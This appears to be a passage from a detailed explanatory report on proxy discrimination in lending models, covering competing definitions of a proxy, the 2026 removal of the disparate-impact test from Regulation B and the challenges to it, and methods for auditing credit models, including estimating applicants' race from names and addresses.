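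"Husband" scores lower on this measure than its capacity would suggest, because only about 60% of the men in Adult are husbands, which makes sex a poor predictor of being one. The counts published by Weerts and colleagues give an association of about 0.21. Datta and colleagues nevertheless flagged relationship status when they trained a decision tree on this data and treated its income predictions as loan decisions. The tree split on relationship status first, and the feature had both a significant association with gender and a large influence.

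A feature that perfectly reveals a protected attribute is not a proxy if the model ignores it, because it has no influence on the model's decisions. Datta and colleagues required that adding an unused input to a model not change whether the model counts as using a proxy.

The definition has two weaknesses. It can group several terms of a sum into one step, which helps with linear models, but Datta and colleagues' software may miss many weak proxies scattered through a more complicated program. The definition also depends on how the program is written, so two programs that make identical decisions can be judged differently. Datta and colleagues examine the code because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs could meet all of their basic requirements.

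### Causal definitions

All of these definitions rely on associations in data. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, instead start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They define a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute affects, directly or through other variables, and that "we choose to label as a proxy." A variable that only correlates with the attribute does not qualify. Weerts and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which education affects both vocabulary and religious belief, so vocabulary correlates with religion but is not caused by it.

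Kilbertus and colleagues then ask what would happen if someone set the proxy to a different value and let the consequences play out. A model's output R is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The word "do" means that an outside intervention sets the value of the proxy P, instead of its usual causes. The intervention is on proxies such as names because it is hard to say what it would mean to change a person's race and leave everything else alone.

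This can give the opposite answer from a check of the model's inputs. Suppose a house would be worth $50,000 less in a different ZIP code, and a model ignores ZIP code but adds 0.02 to the score for every $10,000 of property value. Changing the ZIP code then lowers the score by 0.10, so the model discriminates by proxy even though the proxy isn't an input. If the lender adds ZIP code to the model and gives the cheaper area a weight of +0.10, the two effects cancel and the proxy discrimination disappears. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, the added term could itself count as proxy use.

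A causal graph alone does not determine which variables count as proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two viewpoints. A skeptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving variable," one whose dependence on the attribute we accept as fair. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts choice of department as a fair reason for the difference would call it resolving. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable labeled as a proxy. If race affects credit scores through wealth, a skeptic would object to using the score until someone justified its dependence on race, while a benevolent observer would accept it unless wealth or the score itself was labeled a proxy.

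The graph is also an assumption. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it is generally impossible to tell from data on the group, the features, the outcomes and the predictions whether a model has the kind of discrimination the skeptic looks for, because different causal graphs can produce the same data. Two lenders with the same data could therefore draw different graphs and reach different conclusions.

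The table applies the definitions to the same five features, with repayment as the outcome. Several answers depend on facts a lender would have to check.

| Feature and group | Reveals the group? | Predicts only through the group? | Proxy use? | Causal proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code, race | Often, where housing is segregated | No, it also reflects income and wealth | If the model sorts ZIP codes along racial lines | If race affects where people live and we object to that path |
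| Credit score, race | Partly | No, according to the Federal Reserve | If the association exceeds the auditor's minimum | Only if we label it one |
| Length of credit history, age | Yes, for long histories | No, if it predicts repayment at a given age | If the model singles out long histories | Age affects it, but we may accept that |
| "Husband," sex | Almost perfectly for men | No, if husbands repay differently from other men | Flagged by Datta and colleagues | Sex affects it, and many would object |
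| Perfect indicator that the model ignores | Yes | Yes, it adds nothing to the group itself | No | Harmless unless it affects other inputs |

### Whether a useful predictor is legitimate

People disagree mainly about whether a feature that strongly predicts a protected attribute is always suspect, or is acceptable if it actually predicts repayment.

Sharma argues for the first position. He works for the lending company Upstart, which funded his paper and has patents pending on some of the paper's methods. He objects that the Federal Reserve's definition depends on the target, the outcome that the model predicts. The same column can be a proxy in one model and not in another, even though it reveals the same information about applicants in both. For example, length of credit history might predict default among people of the same age but predict retirement only because it reflects age. A lender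 with many models would have to repeat the test for each one and could not keep a single list of suspect features.

Whether it is fair to use a feature often depends on the purpose. A definition that ignores the target treats a strong predictor of default the same as a useless column with an equal link to race, so it would rule out much of what lenders legitimately use. Sharma's measure ignores the target, but he considers the target when deciding what to do with the measurement. He accepts that credit scores differ between demographic groups, but makes an exception for them because, he says, practitioners have reviewed them and agreed that they do not present a risk of disparate treatment. He also suggests using such accepted features as reference points for deciding how much capacity is too much.

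Datta and colleagues use software to find proxy use and leave a person to decide whether each instance is acceptable. For example, in a Japanese credit data set, a model relied on joblessness, which was associated with gender. They suggest that a lender could defend its use as relevant to creditworthiness.

Hellman thinks part of the dispute comes from using "proxy" to mean two things. The word can describe a relationship between a feature and a group. She sees no way to choose among the competing definitions of that relationship, since people use the word in all of these ways. Calling a feature a proxy can also mean that we should treat a decision based on it as if it were based on the protected attribute. This is a claim about what lenders ought to do, so statistics alone can't establish it. If the claim holds, using the feature requires a much stronger justification, though it isn't always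 wrong.

This explains how someone can accept the Federal Reserve's test for the Facebook group but not for ZIP code. In earlier work, Hellman proposed and then criticized an alternative definition, that a feature is a proxy if a history of discrimination explains its correlation with the group. ZIP code would count because discrimination helped segregate American cities, but the Facebook group would not, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's support even in a society that had never mistreated them. Credit scores might well count too, to the extent that past discrimination explains differences in wealth, so this definition could cover much more of ordinary lending than the ZIP code example suggests.

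### When the target is a biased decision

The defense that a feature "genuinely predicts" the outcome is strongest when the outcome is repayment, which a lender has good reason to care about. It is weaker when the model is trained to copy loan officers' decisions. In the original two-neighborhood example, a column recording only group membership would be useless for predicting repayment, but it would help predict the officers' decisions because the officers discriminated.

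The Federal Reserve's test offers some protection because it controls for group. In the same example, neighborhood had no weight once the model included group, so the test would correctly identify it as a proxy. But this works only because the officers penalized every member of B equally.

Real decision-makers may have to guess who belongs to which group, as St George's did. Suppose that 80% of B's applicants have a surname that loan officers associate with B, and that none of A's applicants do. The officers approve 55% of applicants with such a surname and 80% of everyone else, which again gives B an approval rate of 60%. The surname now lowers the approval rate by 25 points even among B's applicants. Because it predicts the decision after controlling for group, it passes the test as a genuine predictor, although the officers used it only to guess who belonged to B.

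The same happens if officers penalize a neighborhood because of who lives there. The neighborhood then predicts their decisions within each group, and the more consistently they apply the penalty, the more legitimate the neighborhood appears as a predictor. Kumar and colleagues give a related warning about fairness measures that compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. If discrimination shaped those outcomes, a model may satisfy the measures and still treat creditworthy applicants unfairly.

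Capacity and proxy use avoid this error because neither is defined in terms of the target. The surname reveals membership in B with certainty, whatever the officers decided. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that capacity matters more when the labels are biased. But a lender cannot distinguish flood risk from prejudice using either capacity or the officers' decisions. To defend a revealing feature in a model that copies those decisions, the lender needs separate evidence that the feature predicts repayment, and it has no repayment records for the applicants its officers turned down.

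## How the law treats a learned proxy

US fair lending law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute or a stand-in for it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. A proxy that a model learned from old decisions, without anyone intending it, is hard to place in either category.

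### Why an unintended proxy is hard to classify

The invented lender's first model subtracted 0.20 from the score of every applicant from group B, which is clearly disparate treatment, no matter how faithfully the model copied the loan officers. Deliberately using a stand-in for a protected attribute is also disparate treatment. Kumar and colleagues mention that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for credit discrimination, has taken enforcement action against lenders for treating people whose primary language was Spanish differently.

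The second model was given only neighborhood, and it subtracted 0.12 for living in South. Its developers may not have known that this weight was related to group B. The officers discriminated deliberately, but they didn't build the model, and a least-squares calculation produced the weight. To call this disparate treatment, a court would have to attribute the officers' intent to the model or decide that intent doesn't matter.

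A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof that the lender intended to discriminate. Kumar and colleagues describe three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that a specific practice disproportionately harms a protected group. With a cutoff of 0.70, the second model approves 80% of A's applicants and 20% of B's, though all are equally creditworthy, so the plaintiff would have little trouble showing this. The lender can then argue that the practice meets a legitimate business need, but that argument is weak here because neighborhood doesn't predict repayment. If South had a real flood risk, the lender would have a partial justification, and the plaintiff would have to identify a less discriminatory alternative that the lender refused, such as a model that uses flood risk itself.

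Disparate impact claims are hard to prove in practice because plaintiffs outside the mortgage market usually have no data on applicants' race. As of 2022, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores on this theory, partly because regulators interpreted "business need" broadly. The theory also concerns outcomes, not how a model reaches them, so it would miss a bank that sorts applicants by race and then equalizes approval rates across races.

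Prince and Schwarcz classify proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact. Since July 2026, federal credit rules have instead counted it as disparate treatment, and only when it is intentional.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, but doesn't mention effects. In 1977, the Federal Reserve Board added an "effects test," another name for disparate impact, to Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act. The Board relied on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976. The Senate's report endorsed *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court had accepted disparate impact claims in employment.

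CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deleted the effects test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for one. The final rule was published on April 22 and has been in force since July 21. It followed an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

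Under the rule's new official commentary, neutral criteria still violate the Act if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender is therefore still liable if it picks neighborhood because it tracks race, but probably not if training produces the same weight, at least while nobody at the lender knows what the weight does.

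Suppose the lender then audits the model and learns that 12 of the 17 points it deducts for living in South come from the officers' prejudice. If the lender keeps the model, it is knowingly applying a proxy, though perhaps only because replacing the model would be expensive. It is unclear whether that amounts to an "intention of disadvantaging" anyone. Commenters asked what evidence would establish disparate treatment, and the CFPB left the question to the courts. In a separate passage on punitive damages, it wrote that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior. A plaintiff could try to use that against a lender that ignored its own audit. But if lenders are liable only for proxies they know about, they have a reason not to audit their models.

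### The dispute over the statute

The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the statutes. The employment laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims prohibit practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race. These phrases refer to consequences, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar wording.

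The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, answers in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modeled the credit law on *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of." The CFPB responds that the Court used that phrase and "because of" in *Griggs* with no apparent distinction.

The critics have a better argument based on the Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgage lending. That section prohibits discriminating against a person "because of race" in making a loan available, and it also doesn't mention effects. But in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this holding and relied on surrounding text, including an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination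 were illegal. The exemptions in the credit law, by contrast, excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status. This difference is real, but it is weak support for the CFPB's position. A court would have to read two similar prohibitions differently because of the appraiser exemption, which Congress added well after the original section, as the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote to the rule.

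Critics also point to the credit law's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. That requirement would make little sense if every violation were intentional. The CFPB thinks the provision could refer to degrees of intention.

Supporters and opponents of disparate impact claims under the credit law both cite the case law. Federal agencies accepted such claims for decades, and Congress amended the law several times without objecting. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law allows them. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted the claims without analyzing the statute's text, and two more have assumed without deciding that they are valid.

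Many commenters argued that disparate-impact liability matters most for automated credit decisions, where intent is especially hard to prove. The CFPB answered that this liability burdens AI developers and could hold back models that would expand access to credit. It also argued that lenders who fear a lawsuit over their results will balance those results by race, which could violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Opponents pointed out that the proposal gave no example of a lender doing so.

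American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* quotes a complaint alleging that the agency acknowledged its changes will probably increase discrimination. In the rule, the agency concedes only that some consumers may be more likely to be denied credit or to pay more, and it expects other laws to limit the harm. The rule does not include an estimate of how many consumers would be affected.

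The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two firms that help lenders comply with fair lending law filed that complaint in Washington on May 27, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file arguments until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston on October 29. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so the CFPB will have to persuade them that its reading is correct. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may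 well agree with the agency.

### What still applies

The change matters less for mortgages. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured by one, and *Inclusive Communities* still allows disparate impact claims under it. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its regulation on these claims. NCLC explains that the repeal wouldn't remove the claims, because they rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. The invented lender could still face a claim over the weight on South.

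Car loans, credit cards, student loans and most business loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act. For these loans, plaintiffs without evidence of intent must either persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading or turn to state law. Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all of these laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover disparate impact, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

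In a 2025 case, a state pursued the student loan company Earnest over an unintended proxy. Earnest's underwriting model used a "Cohort Default Rate," the average default rate on loans associated with a particular college. Like neighborhood, this rate describes a group the applicant belongs to, not the applicant's own record. According to *Disparate Impact Lives*, an analysis by the law firm Paul Hastings, the state attorney general alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. A separate rule automatically denied applicants who didn't have at least a green card.

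The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for fair lending risks and did too little to oversee how staff overrode them, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts AG Settles With Student Loan Lender on AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*. Earnest settled for $2.5 million. It agreed to drop the variable and the immigration rule and to adopt written policies on its use of AI, as reported in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*.

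Because the case settled, no court decided whether the default rate was an unlawful proxy. A college's default rate is plausibly related to repayment, so Earnest might have argued that it had a business need to use it. The 2026 rule weakens the part of the state's case based on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but doesn't affect the part based on the state's own consumer protection law.

The European Union regulates credit models more directly. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. An amendment delayed these duties until December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July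 2026). A directive from 2000 already prohibits indirect racial discrimination in services open to the public. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact and requires no proof of intent.

### Whether a lender may use race data to correct a model

Separating the effect of flood risk from that of prejudice requires data on applicants' race or other protected attributes. In the United States, whether a lender may use such data depends on how it gets the data and what it uses them for.

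Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders are an exception because of the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Other lenders may ask in order to test their own compliance, if they tell applicants that answering is voluntary. The 2026 rule did not change these provisions. Kumar and colleagues report that few lenders run these compliance tests. They cite a suggestion by Rebecca Slaughter, then a federal trade commissioner, and her coauthors that lenders fear the data would support claims against them.

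The Federal Reserve considered lifting the ban in 2003 but kept it, worried that lenders would use the information to discriminate and that voluntary collection would produce data too inconsistent to compare. Many researchers, consumer advocates and members of Congress found the first reason unconvincing. Supporters of collection argue that mortgage data have provided evidence for lawsuits and may have made lenders more careful. Banks have answered that the mortgage requirement is costly and leads to false accusations. The risk of discrimination is real when an underwriter sees the applicant's answer on the form, but smaller if the lender keeps the data from everyone who makes decisions.

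A lender without data on applicants' race can estimate it. One common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses an applicant's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. The CFPB has used it in enforcement cases. Lenders asked the agency to confirm in the 2026 rule that they may still use such estimates to check their compliance, but it declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. In its cost analysis, however, the agency assumes that lenders will continue to evaluate their policies to comply with fair lending laws. This suggests, but does not guarantee, that the CFPB does not regard measurement as illegal in itself.

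Changing the model carries more legal risk than measuring it. A lender that gave B's applicants a lower cutoff would be deciding by group, which is disparate treatment. The 2026 rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, closing one way to openly favor a disadvantaged group.

Suppose the lender instead uses its data on applicants' groups to estimate how much of South's weight comes from prejudice, and then changes the deduction from 17 points to 5 for everyone. The new model doesn't use an applicant's group as an input. An opponent could still argue that the lender acted because of race, since it changed its criteria to improve the results for group B, and the new commentary covers "advantaging" people as well as disadvantaging them. The CFPB's constitutional argument tends to support this view, since the CFPB objects to lenders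 being compelled to analyze outcomes by protected class and possibly change unintended disparities.

The lender could answer that it removed a penalty that existed only because of group membership, and that A's applicants in South gain the same 12 points. This seems the better argument if the lender can show that the officers' prejudice produced the weight, but it is weaker if the lender searched for whichever model approved the most people from B. The rule does not distinguish between these cases. Mortgage lenders are in the most awkward position because the Fair Housing Act gives them a reason to reduce an unjustified disparity, but the new commentary does not make clear how far they may consider race in doing so.

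EU law is clearer for high-risk systems. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows their developers to process data on ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

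## What audits can find in small models

What an audit can find depends on what the auditor has access to. An auditor who has the model can read its weights, run it on altered applications and examine each step of its calculations. An outsider may have only a list of past scores, and someone who reviews the data before training has no model to test. Most audits for proxies also require knowing the protected attribute for at least a sample of applicants.

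### Reading weights and flipping inputs

If a linear model has a column for group, an auditor can find the penalty by reading that column's weight. The invented lender's first model gives membership in B a weight of −0.20. The auditor can find the same penalty without seeing the weights by using a flip test. When the auditor changes an applicant from A to B and leaves everything else alone, the prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Collier used this method at St George's. In a model such as a tree ensemble, the penalty can vary from one applicant to another, so the auditor has to flip many applications.

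Once the lender deletes the group column, two applications that differ only in group give the model identical inputs, so they get identical predictions. Flipping group therefore can't distinguish a perfectly fair model from the ten-feature model that restores 85% of the officers' penalty. Datta and colleagues point out that such tests work only if the protected attribute is an input.

The auditor can instead change an input that signals group, such as neighborhood. Moving an applicant from North to South lowers the prediction by 0.12. This shows that the model uses neighborhood, but not that the deduction is related to group. A model that deducted 0.12 for a real flood risk in South would give the same result.

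Flipping one signal at a time can also understate a penalty that training has spread over several features. In the ten-feature model, each flip changes the prediction by about 3 points, although the groups' average predictions differ by 17. In the example with houses and condominiums, moving a house from North to South lowers the tree's prediction by 12 points and moving a condominium the same way raises it by 12, so the average effect of flipping neighborhood is zero.

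### Searching a model's calculations for proxy use

The software that Datta and colleagues wrote checks every step of a model for both a link to the group and an effect on the decision. It needs the model's code, a sample of applications that includes the protected attribute, and the auditor's minimums for association and influence. It can handle linear models, decision trees, random forests and lists of rules. The search works as follows:

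1. Write the model as a program made of arithmetic and if-then-else rules, and list its sub-computations, from a single comparison such as "lives in South" up to the complete model.
2. Cut out one sub-computation and put a blank in its place. The rest of the program still produces a decision once someone fills in the blank.
3. Measure influence by filling in the blank with the result for a random other applicant and counting how often the decision changes.
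4. Measure the association between the sub-computation's result and the group.
5. Repeat for every sub-computation, and report those that reach both minimums.

For the invented lender with a cutoff of 0.70, "lives in South" has an influence of 0.5, because a randomly chosen replacement comes from the other neighborhood half the time. Its association with group is only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though 80% of South's applicants belong to B. An auditor who uses this measure of association therefore has to set a low minimum for it.

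Comparing every pair of the roughly 48,000 people in the Adult data would take 2.3 billion runs of the program, so the software samples pairs. By the statistical bound it uses, about 18,400 random pairs are enough to estimate influence to within one percentage point 95% of the time.

The search can find some combinations that a check of individual columns misses. In the tree for houses and condominiums, neither neighborhood nor property type is associated with group, but the tree's final decision is, so the search reports the whole tree.

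The clearest finding on real data was the split on relationship status in the Adult data. The Japanese credit data gave a weaker one. They cover 125 applicants and come with an expert's lending rules, one of which rejects unemployed, unmarried women. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on these data with gender left out. The tree's decisions had an association with gender of 0.005, and its first split, on joblessness, had an association of 0.020. With so few applicants, chance could account for much of these associations, and they don't show that the tree had relearned the expert's rule.

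They also examined a promotion rule from a Supreme Court case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters promotion exams but promoted no one, because too few minority candidates qualified under the rule. The rule as a whole had an association with race of 0.044, compared with 0.051 for the part covering lieutenants and 0.060 for the part covering captains. The combined figure therefore slightly understates the link to race within each rank.

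When a sub-computation occurs in several places, the search has to consider every subset of those places, which can make it impossibly slow for a random forest. It also relies on the developer being honest, since someone could rewrite a program to hide a proxy. Most importantly for lending, it can miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong one.

### A faster search for linear models

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved that problem for linear models. They allow the auditor to take any fraction of each term in the model:

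prediction = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

component = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

Here the Xs are the features and the βs are their weights. A component counts as a proxy if it reaches the auditor's minimum on both of these measures:

association = the squared correlation between the component and the group

influence = Var(component) / Var(prediction)

In the ten-feature example, each feature has an association of 0.36 but an influence of 0.02. An auditor who tested the features one at a time and required an influence of 0.05 would dismiss all ten, but the sum of all ten terms has an association of 0.85 and an influence of 1.

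An auditor can't try every set of fractions because there are infinitely many, so Yeom and colleagues search geometrically. They represent each term, and the group, as an arrow whose length shows how much it varies. The angle between two arrows is smaller when their correlation is more positive. Any component closely associated with the group must lie inside a cone around the group's arrow or, if the correlation is negative, around its opposite. The most influential proxy is the longest arrow that the auditor can build inside either cone.

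Finding the longest arrow is still difficult, because a search can settle on one that is longer than its close neighbors but not the longest overall. The researchers therefore replace the combined arrow's length with the sum of the lengths of its parts:

maximize α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ, where cᵢ is the length of the arrow for βᵢXᵢ

This is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves quickly. The sum is never less than the true length, just as a route with turns is never shorter than a straight line. If even the largest sum is too small, this proves that the model has no proxy at the chosen minimums. If the largest sum is large enough, the model may or may not have a proxy. The auditor can measure the component that the search found, but if it falls short, another might still qualify.

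The method took less than a second on each of two data sets, both about crime. One contained scores from the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which rated people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues did not have the police's model, so they fitted a linear model to the scores of about 290,000 people. The fitted model had little proxy use for race. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.03, the largest influence was 0.11. Among those with an association of at least 0.05, it was below 0.01. The faster calculation overstated influence by a factor of three to four.

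Gang membership accounted for much of the proxy use that the audit found. The method lets an auditor exempt one input whose use seems justified. With gang membership exempt, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033. A lender could exempt credit scores in the same way, but someone would still have to decide whether the exemption was fair.

Race was much more prominent in a model trained to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities. A component made from 58 of the 90 inputs had an association of at least 0.85 with the communities' racial makeup and an influence of 0.34. The best single input had an association of 0.73. Another component varied 14.5 times as much as the model's predictions, because other inputs canceled most of its effect. The search can pick out one of two terms that offset each other, so it is debatable whether a model "uses" such a component.

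### Auditing from past scores

Outsiders usually can't inspect a lender's code or run its model. The method in *Distill-and-Compare* needs only a table of past cases with some of their features, the model's scores and the actual outcomes. The auditor uses this table to train a mimic model, which predicts the lender's scores, and an outcome model, which predicts the actual outcomes. Both add up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, so the auditor can compare the two models curve by curve. The auditor includes race in both, even if the lender's model does not use it.

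The method worked on two models whose inputs were known. One was a published formula for deciding whether someone stopped by the New York police was likely to have a weapon. It gave three features weights of 3, 1 and 1. The mimic recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other model produced the Chicago police scores. There, the mimic relied on the eight features that the police said they used and ignored eight others, including race and sex.

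A model can have a racial proxy even if its curve for race is flat. Yeom and colleagues found a weak proxy, mostly in gang membership, in their copy of the same Chicago scores. The invented lender shows how both results can be right. If the auditor's table includes neighborhood and group, the mimic gives South a weight of −0.12 and group a weight of zero, because neighborhood fully explains the scores. The mimic gives B a weight only if the table lacks neighborhood, and that weight is −0.072, the gap between the groups' average predictions.

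If the recorded outcomes are the officers' decisions, the outcome model gives B a weight of −0.20 and South a weight of zero. Comparing these weights with the mimic's shows that the officers' penalty on members of B became a penalty on residents of South in the lender's model.

With real secret models, the results are harder to interpret. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its mimic rated Black defendants as riskier than the outcomes justified, and White defendants as less risky. But no mimic predicted the scores well, and the typical error was about 2 points on a 10-point scale. The mimic and outcome models also tended slightly to make their larger errors on the same people, which suggests that the table lacked a feature that mattered to both. The curve for race may therefore include the effects of missing features.

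The only lending example used loans from 2007 to 2011 on the online platform Lending Club. The outcome model linked having a mortgage to a higher risk of default around the housing crisis, and the platform's ratings reflected this link far less. The researchers reported no finding about race.

### Reviewing features before training

Lenders often look for proxies by reviewing individual features rather than how a model combines them. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Reviewers typically ask whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it is highly correlated with a protected attribute. Some institutions sort features into green, yellow and red lists. Interviewees complained that regulators had given them no definite measures or thresholds.

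At many lenders, only a separate compliance team, not the model developers, is allowed to see applicants' race. One institution lets its developers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could indirectly learn about applicants' demographics. This separation keeps race out of the models, but it also makes a search like that of Datta and colleagues harder, because the search requires both the code and the demographic data.

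Sharma, whose employer, the lending company Upstart, funded the work, designed a test to make the review of features more consistent. It starts from his measure of capacity, the group's share of applicants in the feature's most revealing region. A region is one value of a categorical feature or a range of a numeric one, such as a tenth of the applicants. The test flags the feature if that share is at least

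T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The group's share of all applicants is π. B is the strength of evidence the lender requires, meaning how many times higher the odds of belonging to the group must be in that region than overall. A fixed cutoff of 95% would treat groups unequally because it would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half of all applicants, about 614 for one that makes up 3%, and only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%.

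Sharma compared the test with other measures on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of which belonged to the group. He gave three features equally revealing regions, each with a B of 19. The table shows the average results.

| Artificial feature | Highest group share found | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises steadily with the feature | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Group concentrated in one middle range | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
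| Yes-or-no feature, "yes" for 1% of people | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

AUC and correlation barely detect the concentration in the middle range, whereas the new measure gives similar results for all three features. But all three results are below 0.826, the threshold the features were constructed to meet. The test passed that threshold on average for all three features only when he made the regions more revealing, with a B of 40.

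On the Adult data, with B set to 19, the test flagged "husband" for men, and "wife" and work in private households for women. It flagged Jamaica and Haiti as countries of origin for Black people and nine values for Asian and Pacific Islander people. It also flagged Ecuador for people whose race was recorded as "other." Only 27% of people from Ecuador belonged to that group, but this was strong evidence because the group made up just 0.8% of the data. Mutual information had ranked the United States as more informative about Asian and Pacific Islander people than China, India or Vietnam.

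In the two-neighborhood example, B makes up half of all applicants and 80% of those in South. Living in South raises the odds of belonging to B from 1 to 4, so its strength of evidence is 4. The test flags neighborhood if the lender requires a strength of 3 (a threshold of 0.75), but not if the lender requires 19 (a threshold of 0.95). The model still passes on 36% of the officers' bias. With ten features like this one, the stricter setting would again flag nothing, and the model would pass on 85% of the bias. For houses and condominiums, the test finds no evidence at either setting.

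Conversely, suppose 1% of applicants have some rare value and all of them belong to B. A linear model with only that feature would restore about 1% of the average gap, but it would score those applicants about 10 points below everyone else. The test is therefore useful for finding small groups that a model could single out, but a poor guide to how much bias a model will reproduce overall.

### When race is a guess

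Estimates of race from names and addresses are often wrong. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked such estimates against the reported race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Assigning each voter the most likely race mislabeled 32% of Black voters as White. *STRATA* (2025) reports that estimates from surnames and addresses are wrong for about 15% of Florida voters, and that they often mistake minority residents of affluent neighborhoods for White people.

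These errors can make a gap look smaller. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the size of the effect for two groups in one area, assuming that a person's name affects the outcome only through race:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

The two errors, e₁ and e₂, are the shares of people in each assigned group who belong to the other group. Suppose an auditor of the invented lender guesses group from neighborhood alone and labels everyone in South as B. One in five people in each assigned group is mislabeled, so the officers' 20-point gap appears to be 20 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 12 points.

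The same guess exaggerates the model's gap. The average predictions for A and B differ by 7.2 points, but the auditor would compare South with North and find 12. The formula no longer applies because the model's predictions depend directly on neighborhood, which is also the basis for the guess. Seeing a 12-point gap in both cases, the auditor would conclude that the model had copied all of the officers' bias.

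Audits that guess people's race have made disparities look both larger and smaller than they were. Xin and colleagues matched voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Using reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Misclassifying voters should by itself have reduced the difference to $1.71, but the estimate using guessed race was $3.42. The mistakes in guessing race were related to neighborhood conditions that were also related to premiums. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) describes a study of online small-business loans in which the approval gap was 1.4 points using guessed race, but 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from images.

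Better statistics can reduce the errors that come from guessing race. In the Florida records that Chasalow and colleagues examined, assigning each voter a single race overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4. Using probabilities is not enough on its own, since the small-business study used them and still had the problem. Fisher and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Stratyfy, propose a regression that treats the probabilities differently and can guess race without using addresses. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, it cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The method still requires that names have no effect on approval except through race.

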